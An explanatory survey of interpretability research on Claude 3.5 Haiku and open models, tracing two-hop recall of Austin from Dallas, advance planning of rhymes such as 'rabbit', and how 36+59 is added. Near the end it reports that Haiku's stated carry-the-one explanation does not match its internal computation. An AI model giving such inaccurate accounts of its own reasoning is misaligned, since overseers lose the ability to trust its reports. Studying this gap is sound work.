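Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", which it gives a probability of 98%. A person would normally find the answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital. Haiku may do the same, or it may have memorised the answer and skip Texas, since its training data probably contains many texts that mention Dallas, Austin and capitals together. Lindsey and colleagues used this prompt as the introductory example in their paper. Other researchers had already been asking whether open models take both steps or recall memorised answers.

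### Earlier work on latent reasoning

Researchers call each lookup of a fact a hop, and the entity that links two hops the bridge entity. In the Dallas question the bridge entity is Texas. Reasoning is latent if the model does it without writing down the intermediate step.

Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, looked for both hops in LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They used 45,595 prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder. To test the first hop, they swapped in a different song, "Thriller", and compared the model's internal states after the two song titles. In about 70% of cases, the state pointed more strongly to "Stevie" with the original song, compared with 50% expected by chance. To test the second hop, they changed the internal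 state to point more strongly to Stevie Wonder. In about 60% of cases, this brought the model's predictions closer to its predictions for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is".

Both tests succeeded together about 40% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. But two unrelated tests with these success rates would both succeed 42% of the time, so the result is weaker evidence than the comparison with chance suggests. Results also varied a lot by question type, and for up to 23% of the 52 types, both hops showed up in more than 80% of prompts. The first hop became more reliable as the models got larger, but the second did not.

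In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) tried to exclude memorised answers. Their example is "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". If a model also answered "Yoko Ono" to "The spouse of Imagine is" or "The spouse of the performer is", they dropped the question for that model. They then copied the model's internal state at "Imagine" into a second prompt that leads the model to describe whatever entity the state encodes. Across six models, the model named the bridge entity (here, John Lennon) in 41% to 78% of cases. In LLaMA 2 13B, which has 40 layers, the bridge entity first appeared at layer 7.7 on average when the model answered correctly. The final answer first appeared at layer 16.9, at the last token of the prompt.

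This order may explain why models sometimes fail even when they store both facts. If the first hop finishes late, the remaining layers may not hold the second fact. Biran and colleagues tested this by copying a state from a later layer back into an earlier one, so that more layers could process it. For up to 66% of the questions a model had answered incorrectly, at least one choice of layers produced the right answer. They picked the best choice after seeing the results, so the figure is an upper limit on how many errors the technique could correct.

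The order does not hold for longer chains. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis on questions with up to four hops. The bridge entity still appeared first on two-hop questions. On four-hop questions in Llama 3 8B, however, the final answer became readable at the last token at layer 4.2 on average, before the first bridge entity became readable at the subject of the question (layer 5.6). Liu and colleagues concluded that models recall many related facts at once in early layers and select among them later. The two-hop Dallas question is therefore a favourable case for a step-by-step explanation.

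Two-hop questions are also harder for models than the Dallas example suggests. In the same study, Llama 3 8B could recall both facts needed for 1,029 two-hop questions but answered only 609 correctly. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* tested newer models on questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death. Without written reasoning, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, since superseded, correctly answered 60% of the two-hop questions and 34% of the three-hop ones, while Anthropic's Opus 4 answered 31% and 7%.

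Two-hop recall appears to depend on how familiar the facts are. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) taught models invented facts, which they could not have seen combined anywhere. The models failed to combine two invented facts but could combine an invented fact with a real one. Even having the facts in the prompt may not be enough. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), models with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, read three birth years and three statements about who was born in the same year as whom. The best model scored about 50% on a two-hop question where guessing would give 33.3%, and most of that advantage over guessing disappeared when 500 tokens of other text were added.

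Dallas, Austin and Texas are all very familiar, which makes it more likely that Haiku can connect them in two steps, but also that it has memorised the result.

### The Dallas graph

Lindsey and colleagues built an attribution graph for the prompt and sorted its important features into six supernodes. Two of them, "Dallas" and "state", respond to those words. The others are less obvious:

- The "capital" group includes four features that respond most strongly to the exact word. It also includes a feature that responds to words for "capital" in several languages, among them Turkish and Hindi.
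- The "Texas" group consists of features for various Texan subjects, none of them tied to one city. One responds to text about the state's law and government. That has little to do with this prompt, but here the features jointly represent the state.
- The "say a capital" group promotes the names of capitals. One of its features raises the scores of US state capitals, and another does more for national capitals.
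- The "say Austin" group promotes that one token. One of its features responds to landmarks in central Texas, and Lindsey and colleagues put it here because of the token it promotes.

The main path starts at "Dallas", which activates "Texas" with some help from "state". Separately, "capital" activates "say a capital". "Texas" and "say a capital" then both raise the score of "Austin", partly through "say Austin" and partly through direct edges to the output. The graph therefore shows both steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin.

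The graph also has an edge directly from "Dallas" to "say Austin", the shortcut one would expect if Haiku had learned to associate the two cities. Lindsey and colleagues concluded that Haiku uses both two-step reasoning and shortcut reasoning on this prompt. The remaining question is how much each contributes.

Oddly, the graph also contains a late feature that becomes active when "Austin" is the likely next token and then lowers that token's score. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that such features regulate the model's confidence. The negative name movers in GPT-2's IOI circuit behave similarly, and Wang and colleagues made a similar guess about them.

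### Suppressing one group at a time

The graph describes the local replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it by intervening in Haiku itself. They set one group's features to −2 times their normal activity and recorded the effects on the other groups and the answer.

Suppressing "Dallas" reduced "Texas" and "say Austin" to zero, while the other groups kept at least 88% of their activity. Haiku's top answers were then Albany (34%) and Sacramento (33%). These are state capitals, but of the wrong states, which is consistent with separate parts of the model identifying the state and naming its capital.

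Suppressing "capital", by contrast, weakened "say a capital" and, downstream, "say Austin", but left "Texas" largely unchanged. When the team suppressed "say a capital" directly, Haiku completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

Lindsey and colleagues tried five suppressions, and four cut the probability of "Austin" to 6% or less. The fifth, which most likely targeted the "state" group, left it at 91%. That group plays only a supporting role in the graph.

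The changes in Haiku's answers are better evidence than the changes in its features. Constrained patching holds the MLP outputs fixed up to a chosen layer, so any direct effect of one feature on another before that layer must match the graph. Effects on later features and on the output may not match it. Lindsey and colleagues regard effects on the output as the most important check.

### Swapping Texas for somewhere else

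If Haiku finds the capital using its representation of Texas, replacing that representation with another state's should produce another capital. Lindsey and colleagues reran the prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and got a graph of the same shape, with "California" in place of "Texas" and "say Sacramento" in place of "say Austin". On the original Dallas prompt, they then suppressed the Texas features and switched on the California features from the Oakland prompt. Haiku answered "Sacramento" with a probability of 97%.

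They did the same with four other places. In every case, they kept "the state containing Dallas" in the prompt and set the Texas features to −2 times their normal activity.

| City in the source prompt | Features switched on | Strength | New answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oakland | California | 2× | Sacramento | 97% |
| Savannah | Georgia | 2× | Atlanta | 78% |
| Vancouver | British Columbia | 8× | Victoria | 92% |
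| Shanghai | China | 8× | Beijing | 66% |
| Thessaloniki | Byzantine Empire | 8× | Constantinople | 93% |

A swap is stronger evidence than a suppression because it predicts a particular new answer. Suppression can change an answer just by doing damage, since almost any large enough disturbance would make Haiku less sure of "Austin". Damage alone is very unlikely to produce "Atlanta" when the researchers insert Georgia and "Victoria" when they insert British Columbia. The swap also shows that the later steps work with a state that didn't come from the prompt. Haiku seems to have a general way of getting from a state to its capital, at least for the places tested.

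Atlanta is more convincing evidence than Sacramento, the best-known result. Sacramento already had a 33% probability in Haiku when "Dallas" was suppressed without a replacement, so it seems to be one of the model's default guesses. Atlanta, at the same modest strength, is harder to explain by anything other than the substitution.

Features for places other than US states had to be injected at four times the strength used for states. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that these features fit less naturally into the mechanism active on this prompt. This is plausible, since the prompt is still about a state and some of the "say a capital" features favour US state capitals. But strong injections are also harder to interpret, because Byzantine Empire features at eight times their usual level might promote "Constantinople" whatever the question. Injecting the same features into a prompt that isn't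 about capitals would help rule this out.

### How much the shortcut contributes

None of these experiments measures the shortcut's effect. Suppressing "Dallas" removes the input to both routes, so it cannot separate their effects. The swaps leave "Dallas" active, so the shortcut presumably still promotes "Austin" while Haiku answers "Sacramento". This shows only that a strong intervention favoring another answer can outweigh the shortcut.

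Suppressing "Texas" blocks the two-step route and leaves the shortcut intact, but suppressing it too strongly can hide the shortcut's contribution. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "say Austin" receives 3 units of input from "Texas", 3 from "say a capital" and 2 directly from "Dallas". If a researcher sets "Texas" to zero, 5 units remain and "say Austin" may well stay active. If the researcher instead sets "Texas" to −2 times its normal activity, it contributes −6, the total falls to −1 and "say Austin" switches off. The shortcut would then look irrelevant, even though it normally supplies a quarter of the input.

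A fairer test would set "Texas" to zero and measure how much of the preference for "Austin" remains. A simpler test, suggested by Biran and colleagues' filter, would be to ask Haiku for "the capital of Dallas" and check whether it still outputs "Austin". The size of the edge in the graph is not a reliable guide either, because a cross-layer transcoder can represent several steps in the original model as one.

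### Gemma and other open models

In the replication by Anthropic and four other organisations, Lindsey and colleagues gave Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, the prompt "The state containing Dallas has its capital in". Its graph showed "Texas" features leading to "say Austin" features, along with shortcut paths from Dallas to Austin. A model they describe as relatively weak therefore appears to use the same combination of two-hop and shortcut routes as Haiku. However, both results come from transcoders and attribution graphs, so they could share the same distortions.

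The interventions also work on an open model. In a demonstration on Neuronpedia, suppressing the "capital" step changed the answer to "Texas", and suppressing the "Texas" step changed it to "Albany". Adding a California feature produced "Sacramento". Albany and Sacramento were also Haiku's top two answers without the information about Dallas, so this version of the California swap would be persuasive only if it also worked with a second state, such as Georgia.

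Neither the Haiku graph nor the Gemma graph shows why the model attends to "Dallas", because the method freezes attention. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) shows the Dallas graph redrawn with an extension from the research group OpenMOSS. The extension adds features for the attention layers and lists which pairs of features cause an attention feature to attend from one token to another. Anyone can now generate such graphs for Qwen3-1.7B on Neuronpedia.

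A graph for one prompt records a single run. According to the joint replication, it can show how a model gets from Dallas to Austin but cannot directly show how the model stores facts in general. Comparing prompts comes closer to showing that. *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) swapped Dallas for Oakland and found that 64% of early-layer features carried over to the new prompt, while the late features that promote a particular word were specific to the answer. This is roughly what one would expect if different cities share the early part of the circuit and differ at the end.

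In the broadest test so far, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced circuits in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for 50 questions about cities, states and capitals. Their paper, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, uses the model's own neurons instead of transcoder features. For Dallas, they picked out 23 neurons with meaningful descriptions, which fell into the same six groups as in Haiku. Changing the activity of any group except "state" changed the model's top answer.

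Arora and colleagues then varied the activity of one neuron from the "say a capital" group on all 50 questions. On most of them, this could switch the top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". So the name of the state was usually available inside the model when it produced the capital. The test does not show that the model used the state to find the capital. Showing that would require repeating the Texas swap across many cities, but Arora and colleagues changed the "Texas" neurons only on the Dallas question.

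## Planning a rhyme: the carrot and rabbit couplet

The Dallas question needs only a one-word answer, but in a couplet, the most constrained word comes at the end of a line that the model has yet to write. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the heading "A rhyming couplet:" and the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it,". Choosing the most likely token at each step, Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

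The second line has to rhyme and make sense. Haiku could improvise, writing a plausible line and looking for a rhyme only when it reaches the last word, at the risk that no rhyming word fits. Or it could choose "rabbit" before it starts the line and write towards that word. The researchers expected Haiku to improvise, with features for the rhyme and features for the meaning combining at the last word. Anthropic wrote in its summary of the research that the team "had set out to show that the model didn't plan ahead".

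### The couplet graph

Lindsey and colleagues traced the graph back from "rabbit" and found that much of it ran through the newline token, which ends the first line. Haiku processes that token before it has written any of the second line. The main path has three steps:

1. Features active on "it", the last word of the first line, activate features for rhymes with "eet", "it" or "et".
2. These activate features for words that could end the next line, among them "rabbit" and "habit". They are active at the newline.
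3. The candidate words then excite "say rabbit" features at the last token before the rhyme, which raise the score of "rabbit".

Other features in the full graph promote words containing an "ab" sound, to match "grab".

At least in open models, the rhyme features are cruder than they appear in the diagram. In their joint replication, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues found that models rhyming with "bent" used features for words ending in "-nt", "-en" and even "-es", as well as features for "-ent". They could not tell whether the models combine these rough cues or the transcoder had split a single rhyme into several features.

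The planned-word features are not specific to planning. A "green" feature from another poem responds to the word "green" in many contexts, including when it is misspelled. It counts as a plan only because it is active at a newline, where "green" is neither the current word nor the next one.

A second graph, traced back from "like", tests whether the planned word affects the rest of the line. The same "rabbit" features appear in it and promote a group of comparison features, which are active before phrases such as "like a". So Haiku seems to have chosen a comparison partly because it could end in "rabbit".

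### Changing the planned word

As in the Dallas example, the researchers tested the graph by intervening in Haiku. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features at the newline, Haiku tended to end the line with "habit" instead. The words before it changed too, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit", which no longer contains a comparison. They also resampled the whole line 500 times for each intervention and found that its structure changed to suit the new ending.

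The researchers then steered at each token in turn, suppressing "rabbit" and "habit" and injecting "green". This affected the line's last word only when they steered at the newline. The injection is more informative than the suppression, because the "rabbit" and "habit" features are active only at the newline and can't be suppressed elsewhere, while "green" can be added at any token. Since adding it elsewhere had no effect, later steps seem to read the planned word only from the newline. The graph doesn't show how they retrieve it, because it holds attention fixed.

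In a broader test, the team injected "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 poems. Haiku ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. One poem begins "The silver moon casts its gentle light," and Haiku would normally continue with "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" injected it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit", "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit". The injected word overrode the rhyme in both lines, but each line still leads sensibly to its last word. One of the lines published as a success ends in "a timid hare", so the 70% may include a few near misses. As elsewhere in the paper, the result also depends on how strongly the researchers injected the features.

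The 70% figure measures how often Haiku follows an inserted plan, but gives little evidence of how often Haiku makes its own. Lindsey and colleagues found planned-word features in only about half of the poems they examined, and gave two possible reasons. The cross-layer transcoder may lack features for some planned words, in which case Haiku plans more often than the graphs show, or Haiku may not always plan. A larger transcoder could help distinguish between these explanations, since the share of poems with visible plans should rise if missing features are the problem.

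### What planning has to mean

Whether a model plans depends heavily on how planning is defined. Several earlier studies trained probes, which are small classifiers, on a model's internal activity and treated a probe's ability to predict a later word as a sign of planning. Hanna and Ameisen object that a probe would also succeed on a model that always outputs the same token, or one that counts 0, 2, 4, 6, though neither task requires planning.

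Hanna and Ameisen also showed this problem in practice by giving models the first sentence of a story and asking for a second sentence that introduced a new animal. In Llama-3 8B, a probe could predict which of four common animals the model would introduce, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of 0.6 to 0.7. Hanna and Ameisen then replaced everything the model had computed at the last token of the prompt with the activity from a prompt that led to a different animal. In every model they tested this way, the other animal appeared in fewer than 10% of cases. The information was present at that position, but the models mostly didn't rely on it.

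The same caution applies to studies of how far ahead models plan. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that models trained on an artificial grammar carried information mainly about the next few tokens, while models trained to find paths carried information about tokens further ahead. In *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026), signs of planning in a Llama and a Qwen model weakened sharply with distance when the models generated random samples. Both results concern how much a model's activity reveals about later tokens, which limits what the model could be planning but doesn't show that it plans.

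Hanna and Ameisen therefore set two conditions, both causal, and modelled them on the couplet experiment:

- **Forward planning:** the model has an internal representation of a future word or concept, and this causes it to produce that word more than one token later.
- **Backward planning:** the same representation causes the model to write earlier words that make the planned word fit.

Their example of the difference is "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may already represent Austin when it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later, which would meet the first condition. To meet the second, the representation of Austin would also have to cause the model to write "is". That is unlikely, because "is" would come next whatever the capital was.

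Haiku meets both conditions on the carrot couplet. The evidence for the second condition is thinner, because it consists of one graph and a set of sample lines. Lindsey and colleagues showed that the line changes with the planned word but did not measure how much the new line raises that word's probability.

A model might plan a particular word, such as "rabbit", or only keep track of the sound it has to match. The first line already fixes the sound, so a model can remember it without choosing how the next line will end. Most tests on open models have changed the sound, so they are weaker evidence for the kind of planning seen in Haiku.

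### Planning one word ahead

A plan can span as few as two words. In a discussion of *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* on the forum LessWrong, one of the Claude researchers gave an example that the team had left out of the paper. When asked what you call someone who studies the stars, Claude answers "An astronomer". To write "An" rather than "A", it has to predict that the next word starts with a vowel.

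Hanna and Ameisen tested this systematically on five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. They wrote 458 descriptions of professions and objects, such as "Someone who handles financial records is", and checked whether each model continued with "a" or "an". Only 105 descriptions call for "an", so those are the real test. The two smallest models always chose "a". The 14-billion-parameter model correctly chose "an" for more than 80% of the 105, and the models in between improved with size.

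In a similar test with sums about animals, the smaller models gave the right number but the wrong verb, writing things like "there are 1 dog", so their problem was using the upcoming number in time to choose the verb.

The graphs for the article task contain features for the planned word, such as "accountant", that are active before the model writes the article. Switching these features off made "an" less likely when it was the correct article. Multiplying their activations by five in cases the models had got wrong made "an" much more likely, even in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, while boosting random features did not help. Neither change had much effect when the correct article was "a", perhaps because models write "a" by default.

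When Hanna and Ameisen changed the planning features while freezing all the others, the effects became much weaker, so most of the influence must pass through intermediate features that promote one article or the other. This is evidence against the simpler explanation that the "accountant" feature happens to raise the score of "an" directly. A model might also treat "an accountant" as a single long word, but that is less plausible for "is 1 dog". The approach did not extend to Spanish, where the models had few planning features for nouns that determine the choice between "el" and "la".

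Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, found a similar effect in smaller models. They tested 23 open models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. When they steered the models at the question mark, from an answer like "eye" towards one like "heart", all 23 used "an" less and "a" more. A small model can therefore respond to a planned noun that researchers insert, even if it rarely makes good use of one it plans itself.

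### Couplets in Qwen-3

Couplets proved much harder. Hanna and Ameisen collected 985 first lines on 43 topics and had each Qwen-3 model write the second line. The 14-billion-parameter model produced an exact rhyme about 60% of the time. Its graphs mostly show something close to improvisation, with little sign of a plan when the model starts the second line. Near the end of that line, features that mark the approaching line ending cause the model to attend back to the end of the first line, retrieve the rhyme sound and choose a word that fits.

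To test for forward planning, researchers suppressed the rhyme features at the end of the first line and boosted those from another couplet. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time. This is a fair success rate for models that don't always rhyme, so the first condition, forward planning, holds.

Hanna and Ameisen tested for backward planning by comparing lines that models wrote while steered towards a new rhyme with lines they wrote without steering. They cut the last word from each line and had the steered models complete it. If the steered lines had been building up to the new rhyme, they should have been easier to finish with that rhyme, but the models produced it about equally often from both kinds of line. With steering switched off, the models could still finish the steered lines with the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time, so the wording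 of those lines evidently allowed either rhyme.

Steering changed the words in the middle of the line, and in the larger models it changed them more than random sampling would. But these words can change without leading up to the line's ending, so a difference alone doesn't meet the second condition. A few graphs for the 14-billion-parameter model showed planning over a shorter distance. For example, a "night" feature was active before the model wrote "in the night". When Hanna and Ameisen steered on such features in ordinary prose, about 10% of the 14-billion model's outputs were coherent, contained the word and had adapted the phrase before it. The percentage was lower for smaller models.

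Ameisen also worked on the Claude studies, so this mostly negative result comes partly from the same team. It may be too negative because the rule for finding rhyme features missed many of them, as the researchers acknowledge, and a partial change to the rhyme could leave the old plan partly in place.

### Other open models

Maar and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion with simpler tools. They criticised the Haiku evidence for relying on a few persuasive examples from one closed model. They averaged each model's activity over lines with one rhyme and subtracted the average for another, which did not require training transcoders. Adding this difference, slightly enlarged, to a single token at the end of the first line changed the rhyme in all 23 models.

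To test for backward planning, Maar and colleagues deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then asked the model to supply the missing word. For example, "And stood for years, enduring every ..." had ended in "trick" to rhyme with "brick". Without the first line, a model should restore the right sound only if the rest of the second line suggests it. Every model did so more often than chance. The models recovered the new rhyme from lines written under steering about as well as they recovered the original rhyme from ordinary lines. Maar and colleagues concluded that this kind of planning is universal, starting at 1 billion parameters.

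Both papers tested Qwen-3, so the disagreement is at least partly about method. Hanna and Ameisen changed selected features and kept the first line. Maar and colleagues removed the first line and shifted the whole internal state toward another rhyme, at whichever layer and position worked best. Their test can also pick up shared subject matter. A first line that ends in "night" and the line after it are both likely to be about the night, so "light" would be a natural last word even without a plan. Steering reduces this problem but may not remove it, because the average state for words like "night" and "bright" probably carries some of their meaning as well as their sound.

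The position of the steering matters too. Most of the models responded strongly only when Maar and colleagues steered at the last word of the first line, which is close to giving the model a different word to rhyme with. Steering at the newline, where Haiku represents its candidate rhymes, had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. In Gemma2 9B, Maar and colleagues found two attention heads that attend to the last word and the newline and carry the rhyme forward, a step that the Haiku graph leaves out. On four example couplets, changing those two heads alone reproduced between 59% and 93% of the steering effect.

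*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) tested 14 open models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, probes could predict the coming rhyme from the model's state at the newline. Ma and Rui then replaced that state with one copied from a run with a different rhyme, such as "fear" instead of "fright". Only Gemma-3-27B switched to the new rhyme, doing so 63% of the time at the best layer. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B hardly ever switched, and continued to draw the rhyme from the last word of the first line.

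In Gemma-3-27B, information about the rhyme moves to the newline at around layer 30. Five attention heads move most of it. Changing only the information they copied from the rhyme word produced the new rhyme 57% of the time. The experiments used five pairs of prompts, so these percentages are rough, but the gap between Gemma-3-27B and the other models is too wide to be due to sampling. Model size alone can't explain the gap either, since the Llama model is more than twice as large.

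Two studies of much smaller models did not find rhyme planning. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave the carrot line to Gemma-2-2B, which continued with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". To count as evidence of planning, a feature had to promote the future word, and suppressing the feature had to change the next token, change at least one word in between and remove the future word. No feature met all these criteria. The features for "habit" mattered only at the last step, so the model had reached a good rhyme by improvising.

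The same model did seem to plan when writing code. In a program that sorts pairs by their second element, a feature for the upcoming index "1" was active before the model wrote the comma that precedes the sorting rule. When Nainani and colleagues suppressed this feature, the model closed the bracket without writing the rule. Across 60 programming tasks, the model switched between planning and improvising, sometimes from one token to the next.

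The other study, Jacopin's *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026), began as a replication. It used cross-layer transcoders on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, and reported that steering worked at a single position, as in Haiku. According to a July 2026 correction, this position was the final token of the prompt, and the newline had no causal effect in either model. In the main example, the prompt already included all of the last line except its final word. The experiment therefore steered the next word, a possibility that the newline result in Haiku was meant to rule out.

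More recent evidence on Claude comes from a method that does not use transcoders. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe a model's internal activity in words and another to reconstruct that activity from the description. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* reports that when Claude Opus 4.6 completed a couplet, the descriptions showed it planning in advance to end with "rabbit". This makes it less likely that the planned words in Haiku were an artefact of the transcoder. However, a description alone meets neither of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions, because it does not show that the planned word affects what the model writes.

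## Adding 36 and 59

A sum has one right answer, and there are only 10,000 ways to add two numbers from 0 to 99, so Ameisen and colleagues could check the features behind Claude 3.5 Haiku's addition on every such problem. They traced Haiku's answer to "calc: 36+59=". They included the prefix "calc:" because they wanted to compare Haiku with the small test model 18L, which does much better with it. Haiku doesn't need the prefix. On these prompts, Haiku is always right and 18L is right 98.6% of the time.

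The graph suggests that Haiku works out the last digit and the approximate size of the sum separately, then combines them. It doesn't seem to use the method taught in schools, which is to add the ones, carry if necessary and then add the tens. It also doesn't seem to rely on memorised answers, although there are few enough problems that it could have memorised them all.

### Two pathways to 95

Haiku puts the answer together at the "=" token, after attention heads bring information about both numbers there. One pathway handles only the last digits. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature that Ameisen and colleagues label "_6 + _9", where the underscore stands for any digit. They call this a lookup feature because it works like an entry in a memorised addition table. The lookup feature activates features for sums ending in 5.

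The other pathway approximates the sum. Features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activate a lookup feature for that rough combination, which activates a feature for sums near 92. The published diagram also shows a path of intermediate precision that helps narrow the range.

Neither result alone determines the sum, because twenty of the possible sums end in 5 and several are near 92. If the size pathway narrows the sum to, say, 88 to 97, only 95 also ends in 5. Features for sums ending in 95 then promote the answer.

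This works without a carry, but only if the estimate is precise enough. If the size pathway represented only that one number is in the thirties and the other in the fifties, the sum could be anything from 80 to 98, and both 85 and 95 would fit a final digit of 5. The pathway therefore needs more information than the tens digits, and the features for "near 36" and "near 60" provide it.

### Operand plots

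To see what each feature does, Ameisen and colleagues drew an operand plot for it, a 100 by 100 grid. Each square is one problem, with the two numbers as its coordinates, and the shading shows how active the feature is at "=". They took the idea from *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024), where the plots describe single neurons.

In these plots, a feature that responds to only one of the numbers produces stripes parallel to an axis, and a feature for a particular sum produces a diagonal line. The plot for "_6 + _9" shows regularly spaced dots at the problems where one number ends in 6 and the other in 9.

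An operand plot covers every problem in the domain, unlike a sample of text excerpts, so it completely describes the feature as a function of the two numbers. The description is exact only for prompts of this form, and the same feature may do other things in other contexts.

The small domain also made global weights easier to use, because it reduced interference between unrelated features. Ameisen and colleagues kept only the features active on at least 10 of the 10,000 problems, and most of the connections among these made sense given the plots. Features for the operands feed lookup features, which feed features for the sum. For example, features that promote numbers ending in 5 receive input from the "7 + 8" lookup features as well as the "6 + 9" ones. The graph for 36 + 59 is therefore an instance of a more general pattern. 18L has similar families of features, but they are less precise.

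### Why the lookup step is necessary

A feature for sums of 5 would seem to need only the two numbers as input. Ameisen and colleagues showed that it needs something in between. Their argument applies to any unit that adds up its inputs and becomes active when the total passes a threshold. For the problem x + y, the total is

h(x, y) = u(x) + v(y) + c,

where u(x) is the contribution of the first number, v(y) is the contribution of the second, and c is a constant. A feature for sums of 5 has to be active on both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Adding the totals for these two problems gives

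h(1, 4) + h(2, 3) = u(1) + v(4) + u(2) + v(3) + 2c = h(1, 3) + h(2, 4).

If both totals on the left are above the threshold, at least one on the right must be too, so the feature will also be active on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, whose sums are 4 and 6. Ameisen and colleagues call this the parallelogram constraint. On an operand plot, the four problems are the corners of a rectangle, and a feature active at two opposite corners must be active at at least one other corner. A clean diagonal line breaks this rule, so no unit of this kind can produce one directly from the operands.

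A lookup feature solves the problem by responding to only one combination. If u(1) = 1, v(4) = 1, every other contribution is zero, and the threshold is 1.5, the feature is active only on 1 + 4. A similar feature can detect 2 + 3, and a later feature that takes input from both will respond to either problem but not to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. The "_6 + _9" feature likewise responds to one combination of last digits.

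The proof depends on the two numbers' contributions being added together. Transcoder features work this way by design, and Ameisen and colleagues describe the model's own neurons in the same way. But Llama's MLP layers are gated, so each neuron multiplies two separate totals. Suppose 1 and 2 contribute +1 and −1 to one total, while 4 and 3 contribute +1 and −1 to the other. The product is positive for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 and negative for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, which a single total could not achieve. A transcoder trained on Llama might therefore need a lookup step that Llama itself can do without.

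### Suppressing the 6 and the 9

Ameisen and colleagues tested the graph by reversing the sign of each group's activity in Haiku, as they had done with the acronym in 18L. The pathways were largely separate. Suppressing the last-digit features of either number weakened "_6 + _9" and the features for sums ending in 5, but left the features for sums near 92 mostly intact. Suppressing the rough-size features weakened the size pathway but not the last-digit pathway.

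The changes in Haiku's answers are harder to explain. Haiku confidently answered 98 when the "6" feature was suppressed, and it answered 91 when the "9" feature was suppressed. If the size pathway still put the sum in the nineties and the last digit came from adding the remaining digit to itself, 9 + 9 = 18 would explain the 98, but 6 + 6 = 12 would predict 92 rather than 91. Ameisen and colleagues reported both results and warned against relying on such "numerology".

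The doubling explanation correctly predicted one of the two answers, which is weak support. If suppression left Haiku with one of the nine wrong last digits at random, at least one answer would match the prediction 21% of the time. There is also no strong reason to expect doubling. Reversing a feature's sign gives it a negative activity, which never occurs when the model runs normally, so the experiment doesn't show how Haiku would behave if the 6 were merely missing. Both answers begin with 9, as they should if a separate pathway determines the size, and this is better evidence.

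Interventions later in the graph made the answer less precise. When the team suppressed "_6 + _9", Haiku's probability spread over a range of about five numbers. This suggests that the size pathway is accurate to within a few units, which is enough for the method to work. Suppressing the features for sums ending in 95 spread the probability over a wider range.

### Journals, star tables and longer calculations

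The "_6 + _9" feature is also active in texts without a plus sign. In one table of astronomical measurements, an observation starts at minute 6, and the earlier ones lasted 38 or 39 minutes. The feature is active exactly where Haiku has to predict the observation's end time, minute 45.

Another text cites volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, and Haiku has to supply the year, 1995. The year is the volume number plus 1959, so its last digit comes from 6 + 9. The attribution graph contains five features that also appear in ordinary sums, as well as features for journals founded around 1960 and for journals founded in years ending in 0.

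Anthropic's researchers then replaced the "_6 + _9" features with "_9 + _9" features, and Haiku's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. This was only one swap on one citation, but like the Texas swap, it tested whether a particular new answer would appear. The researchers also supplied the "9 + 9" themselves, whereas with 98 they could only guess at it from the answer.

The same kind of feature can also contribute to an intermediate sum. Haiku correctly completes "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27. By default, the features for 4 + 5 promote "9" as the next token. Other features detect that the expression continues and help make the 9 an input to the multiplication instead. How Haiku detects that a table or a citation calls for addition is still unexplained.

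### How Haiku explains its answer

The researchers also asked Haiku for the sum in a conversation and then asked how it had found the answer. Haiku replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. That method is correct, but Haiku apparently didn't use it, because the graph for "95" in this conversation contained the same kinds of features as the graph for the short prompt. According to the researchers, Haiku learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training data but learned to calculate through a different process during training, so its explanations need not match how it calculates.

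Haiku does seem to look up 6 + 9, as it describes, but its description and its computation differ on the carry. A missing carry feature would be weak evidence of this by itself, because the graph omits whatever the transcoder failed to reconstruct. The interventions add a little evidence. In the school method, the tens digit depends on the carry from the ones, so disrupting the ones might well have produced an answer in the eighties, but both of Haiku's wrong answers stayed in the nineties.

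### Heuristics, clocks and lookup tables

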